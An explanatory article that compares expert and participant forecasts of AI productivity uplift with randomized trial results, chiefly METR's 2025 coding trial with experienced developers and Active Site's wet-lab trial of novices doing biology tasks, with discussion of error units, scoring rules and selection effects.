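# Forecasts of how much AI will help people, compared with trial results

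## What is forecast, what is measured, and how the two are compared

Researchers who test whether AI helps people with their work sometimes ask other people to forecast the result before it is known. Economists had already done this for experiments on other subjects. The forecasts can then be compared with the measured results, and in 2025 some of the gaps were large. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which programmers expected AI tools to speed them up but worked more slowly with them. In a laboratory trial the same year, forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Forecasters in another survey underestimated AI, expecting models to match top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting years later than they did.

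How much these gaps mean depends on what the forecasters predicted, what the researchers measured and, more than one might expect, the units.

### Uplift trials

Uplift is the change in people's performance that access to an AI system causes. It can be positive, zero or negative. In an uplift trial, researchers measure this change by randomly assigning people or tasks to one of two groups, called arms, one with AI and one without. The arm without AI is the control arm. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be keener or more skilled, or have easier work. Randomization tends to even out such differences between the arms as the number of people or tasks grows, so researchers can attribute the remaining gap in performance to the AI.

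Suppose 100 novices try a laboratory task without AI and 10 succeed, while 20 of another 100 succeed with it. The observed effect is 10 percentage points, but this is an estimate, since a different 200 novices would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, usually a 95% one, which is a range calculated by a method that would include the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. Here the interval runs from just above 0 to just under 20 points, so the data are compatible with forecasts of both 3 and 18 points.

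Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial normally counts as detecting an effect if its interval excludes zero. If the true effect is 10 points, the trial above has a power of about one half. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological tasks, recommends that researchers state which effects their study could and could not have detected.

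The same standard includes a warning that participants in the control arm may still use AI. They usually keep basic internet access, search engines now have AI built in, and nothing stops them from opening a commercial chatbot at home. In the coding trial, developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to. A trial therefore measures the effect of more access to AI compared with less, which may be smaller than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

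### Four things that people call predictions

In a participant forecast, people predict the AI's effect on their work before they do it. They know their own tasks better than outsiders do, but they may also be attached to their tools. In an expert forecast, outside specialists predict a study's result without knowing it. Some surveys also include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

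In other surveys, forecasters predict when a model will reach a given score on a test. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on troubleshooting virology laboratory work that researchers use to compare models with virologists. These date forecasts involve no control arm and no uplift. A model can do well on the test while the people who consult it do no better in the laboratory, so a forecaster can, without contradiction, predict a date that is far too late and an uplift that is far too high.

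An after-the-fact estimate is a participant's judgement, made once the work is done, of how much the AI helped. Charts often show these estimates beside forecasts, although they are not forecasts. They are still partly guesses, because a participant who did a task with AI never saw how the same task would have gone without it.

For all of these, an over-forecast is a forecast of a larger effect, a higher score or an earlier date than researchers later observed, and an under-forecast is the reverse. Surveys about risk also use conditional forecasts, which are predictions of one event assuming another has happened, such as the chance of an epidemic if AI models match virologists. Researchers can check a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true.

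### Why researchers record forecasts

DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) say in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* that researchers must collect predictions in advance because of hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, after hearing a result, that one already knew it. A user quoted on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies for others to forecast, says that when a programme turns out to do little, people find it easy to say "we never thought that would work", and that a record of their earlier predictions helps to answer them.

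Recorded forecasts also change what counts as a surprise. Researchers normally test whether an effect differs from zero, and journals tend not to publish studies that find no effect. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) propose comparing the result with the average expert prediction instead. If the experts expected AI to save 20 minutes, a precise finding that it saves no time is informative because it contradicts their prediction.

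The third use of forecasts is to choose a trial's size before it starts. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) list power calculations among the many places where a study needs a realistic guess at the average effect. Suppose researchers believe that 10% of novices will succeed without AI and 30% with it. They need roughly 60 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If AI raises success only to 20%, their trial has about one chance in three of detecting the effect, and they would have needed about 200 people in each arm. A forecast that is too high can therefore lead to a trial too small to show how wrong the forecast was. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) suggests shrinkage as a remedy, which means moving a forecast toward zero by a factor learned from past forecasting errors before using it to design a study.

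### Measuring the miss

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. A forecaster predicts it will take 80 minutes with AI, and researchers then observe that it takes 95. The forecast effect is a saving of 20 minutes, and the observed effect is a saving of 5.

The signed error is the forecast effect minus the observed effect, here +15 minutes. Because the effect is written as time saved, a positive error means the forecast was too high. The absolute error ignores the sign, so it is 15 minutes. A second forecaster who predicted that AI would lengthen the task to 110 minutes would have a signed error of −15 minutes. The two signed errors average to zero, and the two absolute errors average to 15 minutes. The average signed error therefore shows whether a group tends to forecast too high or too low, but it can make bad forecasters look accurate if their errors cancel.

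The miss is 15 percentage points of working time, not speed. If a task that used to take 100 minutes takes 80, that is 20% less time but 25% more work per hour. If it takes 95 minutes, that is 5% less time and 5.3% more work per hour. Measured as speed, the same forecast therefore misses by almost 20 points. Becker and colleagues report changes in time but call them speedup and slowdown, which they admit is "a mild abuse of language".

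The log-ratio scale gets rid of this ambiguity. One divides the time with AI by the time without it and takes the natural logarithm:

- forecast: ln(80/100) = −0.223
- observed: ln(95/100) = −0.051
- size of the error: 0.172

Inverting both ratios to describe speed instead of time doesn't change the size of the gap between their logs. Logs also make halving and doubling equal and opposite (−0.693 and +0.693), whereas percentages make them −50% and +100%. This matters when averaging forecasts. If one forecaster expects AI to halve the time a task takes and another expects AI to double it, their ratios of time with AI to time without average 1.25, which looks like a slowdown. The inverse ratios also average 1.25, which looks like a speedup. The log ratios average zero. A similar problem arises in the coding trial, where Becker and colleagues asked experts for a ratio but charted its inverse.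 They caution that a person's best guess at a ratio need not be the reciprocal of their best guess at its inverse.

None of this allows for noise in the trial. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial. If it is 0.10 on the log scale, the 95% interval for the time with AI runs from 78 to 116 minutes, which includes the forecast of 80, and the error is 1.7 standard errors. If the trial had about six times as many tasks and a standard error of 0.04, the interval would narrow to between 88 and 103 minutes, and the same error would be 4.3 standard errors. The forecast is equally far off in both cases, so dividing an error by its standard error shows whether chance in the trial could account for the miss but is a poor guide to how big the miss was.

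When a trial counts successes, researchers can either subtract one success rate from the other, which gives a difference in percentage points, or divide one by the other, which gives a risk ratio. (The name comes from medicine, where the thing counted is often a harm.) The two measures can rank forecasters in opposite orders, as these invented rates show.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
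|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Forecaster A | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |

Forecaster A is closer in percentage points, with an error of 5 against B's 10, but B forecast the risk ratio exactly. A forecast too large a difference and too small a ratio. The two measures rank the forecasters differently because both expected too many people in the control arm to succeed unaided. Readers could see that error if each forecaster gave a separate forecast for each arm, but not from a single forecast of "the effect".

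Forecasts for experiments with several treatments can also be judged by rank order. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had academic experts, students and online workers forecast the effects of 15 treatments in a simple online task. The academics had lower absolute error than the undergraduates, business students and online workers, but those groups ranked the treatments as well as the academics did. A trial with one AI arm and one control arm has no set of treatments to rank, so its forecasters have to predict the size of the effect.

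### Averages, probabilities and scoring rules

Studies usually summarise a set of forecasts by its mean or median. If half the forecasters expect AI to save 40% of the time and half expect it to save nothing, the mean and median are both 20%, which none of them expects. In the survey by DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 73 people forecast how far home visits would raise HIV testing in Mozambique. The mean forecast was 0.23 standard deviations (a common unit for putting different outcomes on one scale), with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.27. The individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18, so many were far from the mean. The narrow interval shows how precisely the survey estimated the average forecast, not how closely the forecasters agreed or how sure each of them was.

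The average of several forecasts also tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel. In the study by DellaVigna and Pope, the average expert forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. A single expert's forecast is therefore likely to be less accurate than the mean in the published comparison.

Forecasters can express doubt by giving probabilities, but some ways of scoring probabilities reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that a trial has a 70% chance of finding a benefit, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the benefit appears, 0 if not). Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. If the penalty is instead the square of that distance, known as the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the forecaster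 does better by stating 70%. In general, a forecaster who believes q and states p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

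Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only for forecasters who faced exactly the same situations. A better score in a coding trial than in a biology trial may just mean that the coding result was easier to predict.

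Most forecasts of uplift are single numbers, and the incentive problem is milder for these. Becker and colleagues offered most of their experts $50 minus an amount that grew with the square of the error, but never below zero. They acknowledge that this floor makes the scoring rule improper, since a worse guess no longer lowers the payment once it reaches zero. The floor probably did little harm, because it applies only when a guess misses the true ratio by more than 1. The weak incentive seems a bigger worry, because missing the ratio by 0.15 would have cost an expert about a dollar.

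### What a fair comparison needs

- Forecast and result should refer to the same quantity. The time to a first draft is not the time to a finished piece of work, and a typical person's saving is not the average saving. The form of the question counts as well. When DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt gave some forecasters a slider that ran to 1.0 standard deviation either way, the average forecast was 0.21. With a slider that stopped at 0.5 it was 0.12, although only one person had gone to the top of the shorter slider.
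- The forecaster should have in mind the people and tools that the trial actually used. Someone who pictures beginners with the newest model has not been refuted by a trial of veterans with an older one. In the coding trial the experts received details of the design and the software projects, along with the share of developers who had used AI tools before.
- The forecast should come before the result, and a participant forecast should come before the random assignment too. The developers in the coding trial estimated each task both with and without AI before the coin flip, so they could not shade their estimates to suit the condition they had drawn.
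- Both sides should carry their uncertainty. In the worked example, suppose that the 80 minutes was the average of many forecasts, with a standard error of its own of 0.03 on the log scale. Combined with the larger trial's 0.04, as the square root of the sum of the squares, that makes 0.05, and the miss falls from 4.3 standard errors to 3.4.

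## The coding trial: a forecast speedup and a measured slowdown

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, ran the coding trial between February and June 2025. The trial meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Both the outside experts and the developers expected AI to save time. It slowed the developers down, but afterward they still believed it had saved them some time.

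### The developers and their tasks

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. Other contributors usually review each change before it goes in. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

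Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split the larger ones into pieces of about two hours where possible. The developer then estimated how long each task would take without AI, and how long it would take with AI used "to the best of your ability". After both estimates were in, METR assigned the task to the AI arm or the control arm, in nearly all cases by a simulated coin flip. Developers completed 136 tasks in the AI arm and 110 in the control arm. Because METR randomized tasks and not people, each developer worked in both arms, so the fast programmers could not all end up in one of them.

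In the AI arm, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were near the best available. In the control arm, developers were not allowed to use generative AI but could use search engines. METR checked compliance on screen recordings and found AI use in 3 of 54 control-arm recordings, and no AI use in about 16% of 44 AI-arm recordings.

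Developers reported the time they spent working before submitting a change for review and while making any corrections the reviewer wanted. Time spent waiting for the reviewer didn't count. Self-reported times could be wrong, but on the tasks with usable recordings, METR found almost the same slowdown using the length of the recordings (25%) as using the developers' reports (24%).

### Estimating the effect

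The average task in the AI arm took 34% longer than the average task in the control arm. Some of that was bad luck in the coin flips. Before assignment, developers had expected the tasks that ended up in the AI arm to take 116 minutes without AI, and those in the control arm to take 106, so the AI arm had probably drawn slightly harder work. Scaling the 34% down by that ratio leaves about 22%. Becker and colleagues made the adjustment with a regression:

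log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 if not. β is the effect of AI on the log scale, and exp(β) − 1 converts it to a percentage change. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of +2% to +39%.

METR compares the developers' forecasts with the trial's result, and also uses their forecasts for working without AI to measure how hard each task was. The second use doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate. Programmers often underestimate how long their work will take, but these developers made their estimates before the coin flip, so the habit affects both arms alike. Underestimation also doesn't by itself distort the forecast effect of AI. A developer who expects a task to take 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, when the true times are 120 and 90, has forecast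 the percentage saving exactly.

### What the developers and experts expected

Across all 246 tasks, the developers estimated an average of about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it, a cut of 24%. In an exit survey, Becker and colleagues asked each developer for a single number describing how AI had changed their speed across all their tasks, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Weighted by the number of tasks each developer had done, the answers gave an estimated 20% cut in time.

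The expert forecasts came from 34 economists, most of them academics and PhD students, and 54 machine-learning researchers from AI companies and universities. METR sent them the details of the trial and an introduction to Cursor for anyone who needed it. The trial was still running, so neither METR nor the experts knew the result. Each expert predicted the ratio of the average time without AI to the average time with AI. When converted into changes in completion time, the average forecasts were a 39% reduction from the economists and a 38% reduction from the machine-learning researchers.

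| | Change in completion time | Time with AI ÷ time without | Miss in percentage points | Miss on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | +19% | 1.19 | | |
| Developers, before | −24% | 0.76 | 43 | 0.45 |
| Economists | −39% | 0.61 | 58 | 0.67 |
| Machine-learning researchers | −38% | 0.62 | 57 | 0.65 |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 0.80 | 39 | 0.40 |

All three groups forecast too large a speedup, and the after-the-fact estimate was also too high. Chance in the trial is unlikely to explain errors this large. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale, so the developers' forecast lies almost 6 standard errors from the result and the experts' forecasts more than 8. Even if the true effect were a 2% slowdown, the favourable end of the interval, the developers' forecast would have been 26 percentage points too optimistic and the economists' 41.

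The developers' forecast assumed that they would use AI, while the trial measured the effect of having access to it. If AI had saved 24% of the time wherever developers used it, and they didn't use it in 16% of the tasks, the average saving would have been about 20%. The mismatch between use and access can explain a few points of the forecast error, but not the measured slowdown.

### The experts' ratio and their payment

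The experts were asked to forecast a speedup ratio, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The table shows their forecasts as changes in time instead. A 39% cut means a task takes 0.61 times as long with AI, so the forecast ratio was 1/0.61, or 1.64. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so the observed ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84.

Inverting an average speedup ratio doesn't give the exact average time, whether the average is over several forecasters, as in the earlier example of halving and doubling, or over the outcomes one expert thinks possible. If an expert thinks AI is equally likely to halve the time or leave it unchanged, the ratio is either 2 or 1, with a mean of 1.5. Inverting 1.5 gives a time of 0.67, a cut of 33%. But the time is either 0.5 or 1, with a mean of 0.75, a cut of only 25%. An unsure expert who answers in METR's format will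 therefore seem to expect a bigger saving than if the same expert had answered in minutes. The format adds 8 points in this example, so it may account for a little of the experts' miss of almost 60 points. It can't account for any of the developers' miss, because they gave their forecasts in minutes.

Most experts earned $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero, and about a third could earn up to $100. An expert who forecast a ratio of 1.64 missed the observed ratio by 0.80 and so would have earned $50 × (1 − 0.64), or about $18. An expert who forecast no effect would have earned about $49. Anyone who forecast 1.84 or more, which means a cut in time of at least 46%, would have earned nothing.

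The minimum makes the payment rule improper, because an expert can earn more on average by giving a forecast that differs from what they expect. Suppose an expert sees a 90% chance that the ratio will be 1.5 and a 10% chance that it will be 4. The mean is 1.75, which would be the best answer without the minimum. With the minimum, 1.5 and 1.75 both earn nothing if the ratio turns out to be 4, so the expert earns more by ignoring that outcome. Answering 1.5 earns $45 on average, and answering 1.75 earns about $42. An expert who thought AI might speed the developers up enormously therefore had a reason to leave that possibility out. That would have lowered the forecasts, so the payment rule is unlikely to have caused the over-forecast.

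METR had also defined the ratio for the experts as the average time without AI divided by the average time with AI, with no adjustment for task difficulty. By that measure, the slowdown was 34% and the observed ratio was 0.75, so the experts' forecasts were even further off.

### What the developers got right

The developers were quite good at predicting how long individual tasks would take. Becker and colleagues report a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). This mostly shows that the developers could tell long tasks from short ones, which is possible without knowing anything about AI.

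METR also sorted the tasks by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. On tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time, AI did not slow them down, but it saved them roughly no time. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they had expected a smaller saving. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, but they overestimated how much. METR warns that its data are too thin for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks. If the pattern is real, the forecasts would have been useful for choosing which tasks to give to AI but badly misleading for budgeting hours.

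### Where the time went

The slowdown is surprising because developers didn't have to use AI. If they had noticed it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the effect should have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues conclude that over-optimism was one of the likely causes. Developers who expected AI to help, and kept thinking that it had, may have used it even where it made them slower.

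METR examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear either way on the other ten. Besides over-optimism, the likely causes involve the projects and the tools. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they said that it did worse in large and complicated projects. It also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and doing the work by hand.

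The screen recordings are consistent with this. METR had people label 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and kept 84 hours for analysis. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and were idle for a somewhat larger share. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts. Developers may have forecast the typing that AI would save and overlooked the prompting and checking, but METR did not test this.

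That would explain the forecast better than the after-the-fact estimate, because the developers had done the prompting and checking themselves by the time they made the second one. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, about this gap, and Rush said it was a question "our work does not fully speak to". Working with AI may feel easier, and people may mistake that ease for speed. Some developers reported less effort, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have had good reasons other than speed to keep using it, but the exit survey question was about time.

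### Objections to the trial

*Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) lists many ways the result might be misleading, along with METR's answers. These objections matter here because a flaw might mean either that the measured effect is wrong or that the forecasters were picturing something different from what the trial tested.

The trial had only 16 developers, and METR's main interval treats each task as a separate observation, although tasks by the same person may resemble each other. Adjusting the standard errors for this changed little, while a method that also resamples the developers gave a somewhat wider interval. METR estimates that 12 of the 16 worked more slowly with AI, so the slowdown did not come from just one or two people. Sixteen people are still a weak basis for claims about programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues say they don't claim that their results represent most software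 work. The small sample matters less for judging the forecasts, because the developers were predicting their own tasks and the experts were predicting this particular trial.

Critics also pointed out that many of the developers were new to Cursor. Almost all (93%) had used AI chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor, and METR gave them just a short training session. Yet developers with and without Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each person did made little difference. The one developer then known to have more than 50 hours in Cursor had a speedup of roughly 25%, which hinted that long practice helps. After METR published the paper, a second developer admitted to misreporting their experience and said they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This developer had worked more slowly with AI, and the estimated speedup for the two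 together is roughly zero.

The developers' inexperience with Cursor does not excuse the experts' forecasts, whatever effect it had on the result. METR had told the experts in its briefing that 25% of the developers had used Cursor, but the final figure was 44%. The experts were therefore forecasting for developers who seemed less experienced than they were, and they still expected time to fall by almost 40%.

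The lack of blinding is harder to dismiss. Developers always knew whether they were allowed AI, and no placebo was possible. They might have worked extra hard without AI to outdo it, but Newman argues that the extra effort would wear off, and the slowdown did not fade as the trial went on. They might also have used AI too much because they were in a study about AI. METR had told them to use it as much or as little as they found helpful, but by Newman's count, 176 of the 246 tasks came from developers who said afterwards that they had been experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. These developers slowed down more than those who had used AI as normal, although normal users slowed down too. The experts could hardly have foreseen this, so part of their forecasting error may come from behaviour that the study encouraged.

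Developers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16) and could also arise if AI writes wordier code. Becker and colleagues also found that developers who said AI had led them to do more than planned slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts that they would slow down more.

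Finally, the developers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended tasks where AI might have saved more time. METR had told the experts that the tasks were meant to be as close as possible to the developers' normal work, so the experts may have based their forecasts on a mix slightly more favourable to AI. This doesn't explain the error in the developers' own forecasts, which covered only the tasks they had submitted. Task selection became a much bigger problem when METR tried to run the trial again.

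### The repeat of late 2025

METR began the new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. As before, METR assigned each task at random after the developer had described it, but it paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

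METR estimates that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because of selection effects, meaning that the people or tasks in the study differ systematically from those left out.

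More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. If AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest, it saves 25% overall. But if the developer keeps four of those five out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining six tasks is about 8%.

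METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the speedup. That inference relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would help with. Developers in the early 2025 trial misjudged the size of AI's effect, which is a reason for caution, but they did seem able to pick out the tasks where AI did best, which is the ability the inference needs. METR also thinks the bias is limited, since the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

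After assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest ones, the control arm looks faster than it should. Developers who used agents also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. The pay cut probably made the selection worse, since the same unpleasant work now earned a third as much.

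People who expect a lot from AI are now the hardest to recruit into trials that test how much it helps. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials with the same fixed tasks for everyone. It could also randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each developer works either with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would reduce statistical power and might drive even more of them away.

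### Were the 2025 forecasts early or wrong?

Together, the two trials could mean that the forecasters were right about AI but a year too early. The returning developers' results give this some support. Their −18% is close to the −24% that developers forecast in the original trial, and its interval includes that forecast. The machine-learning researchers' forecast of −38% lies at the edge of the interval, and the economists' forecast of −39% is just outside it. The change from +19% to −18% is also fairly large, at about 2.3 standard errors on the log scale if the two estimates are treated as independent. They are only roughly independent, because the same ten people contributed to both. After talking to participants, METR also thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

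The new developers' results fit this reading less well. Their interval extends only to −15%, so taken at face value it excludes all of the 2025 forecasts. Selection effects may have hidden a larger speedup, but they would also make the −18% estimate unreliable, so it would be wrong to keep that estimate while discarding the new developers' result.

The developers were estimating tasks they were about to do with the tools of early 2025, and the experts were forecasting the result of a trial already under way. If AI saved a quarter of the time a year later, both groups' forecasts would describe 2026 better than 2025, but they would still have been wrong about the trial. They might have made this mistake because, for example, they assumed the tools were already as good as they were about to become. But that can't explain why the developers said afterward that AI had saved them 20%, because they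 were describing work they had already finished.

The forecasters may also have misjudged the setting more than the date. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on old, large projects. An expert who had read earlier trials with short, self-contained exercises could easily have expected too much from AI in a project with a million lines of code. METR's factor analysis fits the conjecture, but the repeat doesn't obviously fit it. The new developers came from a mix that included younger and smaller projects, yet their estimated speedup was smaller than that of the returning developers. This is weak evidence against the conjecture because the intervals are so wide and there was so much selection. Michels and colleagues note that no study they reviewed was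 designed to test it.

### Self-reported speedups in 2026

If the forecasts had only been premature, people's beliefs and the measurements might have moved closer together as the tools improved. Nobody can check this properly, because no reliable trial has measured the effect of 2026 tools on these developers. There are self-reported estimates, which have risen a great deal.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to do tasks 3 times as fast with AI, a 67% cut in time. METR also asked about the value of people's work, because someone might use AI to build a chart in a tenth of the time even though the chart was hardly worth making. On three differently worded questions, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value of their work without AI.

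The 2026 survey also asked people how much AI had multiplied the value of their work in March 2025, when the original trial was running. The median answer was 1.3. If that meant doing the same work in less time, the saving would be about 23%, almost what the trial's developers had forecast, whereas METR measured a slowdown. The respondents may have been right about themselves, since they were different people who mostly worked in other settings. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their later self-reports match their forecasts but not whether either matches their output.

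The original coding trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. There is little basis for using its error to correct the new numbers, because nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same in any unit. The corrected figure also depends on the unit. A 67% cut in time means working 3 times as fast. Subtracting 39 percentage points leaves a 28% cut, or working 1.4 times as fast. On the log scale, the developers in 2025 overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2 times as fast.

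There are some signs that the high answers are too high. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 result may have made them more realistic, which is the explanation METR weakly favours, or it may have made them overcorrect. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

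People can also overestimate how much AI helps if they judge it by the amount of code it produces. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that write code alongside the developer raised the number of lines by 741% and the number of proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the smaller rise in releases to bottlenecks at the stages that still need people.

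The most extreme self-reports come from staff at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying how the company uses AI in its own research and published its report in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and framing, and its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

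Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also considered the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, because staff had answered informal polls with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This doesn't refute the 12-fold figure, because the rate at which models improve is not the productivity of the people who build them. Neither figure came from a study with a control arm.

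## The wet-lab trial: forecasts of how many novices would succeed

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI could help people with work they had never done, whereas the coding trial had timed experienced people on familiar work. Active Site gave novices eight weeks in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with liquids and cells, and counted how many completed a set of biology tasks. Biosecurity specialists cared about the result because a novice who can make a harmless virus with AI's help might be able to make a dangerous one. Before the result was known, 77 forecasters predicted it. Most overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected AI to make a large difference.

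### The novices, the tasks and the models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject.

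Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to the control arm and 77 to the AI arm. The control arm could use the internet but not AI, and Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Active Site added GPT-5 when it came out two weeks before the trial ended, but participants did most of their work with earlier models. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before the random assignment.

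The difference in AI use between the two arms was larger than in most uplift trials. Only 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to using AI during the study, each in at most a quarter of the sessions, and excluding them does not change the conclusions.

The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

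The forecasters predicted the trial's main outcome, which was the share of people in each arm who completed all three core tasks. Someone who completed only two counted as a failure, as did anyone who dropped out before finishing.

### What the trial found

Five people in the control arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9), and the risk ratio is 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, and with AI more than doubling it.

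The intervals are wide because only nine people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. With two more successes in the AI arm, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

On the separate tasks, where more people succeeded, AI looks somewhat better.

| Task | Control arm | AI arm |
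|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The gap was clearest in growing cells, though its interval of −1.8 to +28.1 points just included zero. Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the gap was 17 points and the interval excluded zero. The AI arm also completed this task about six days sooner on average.

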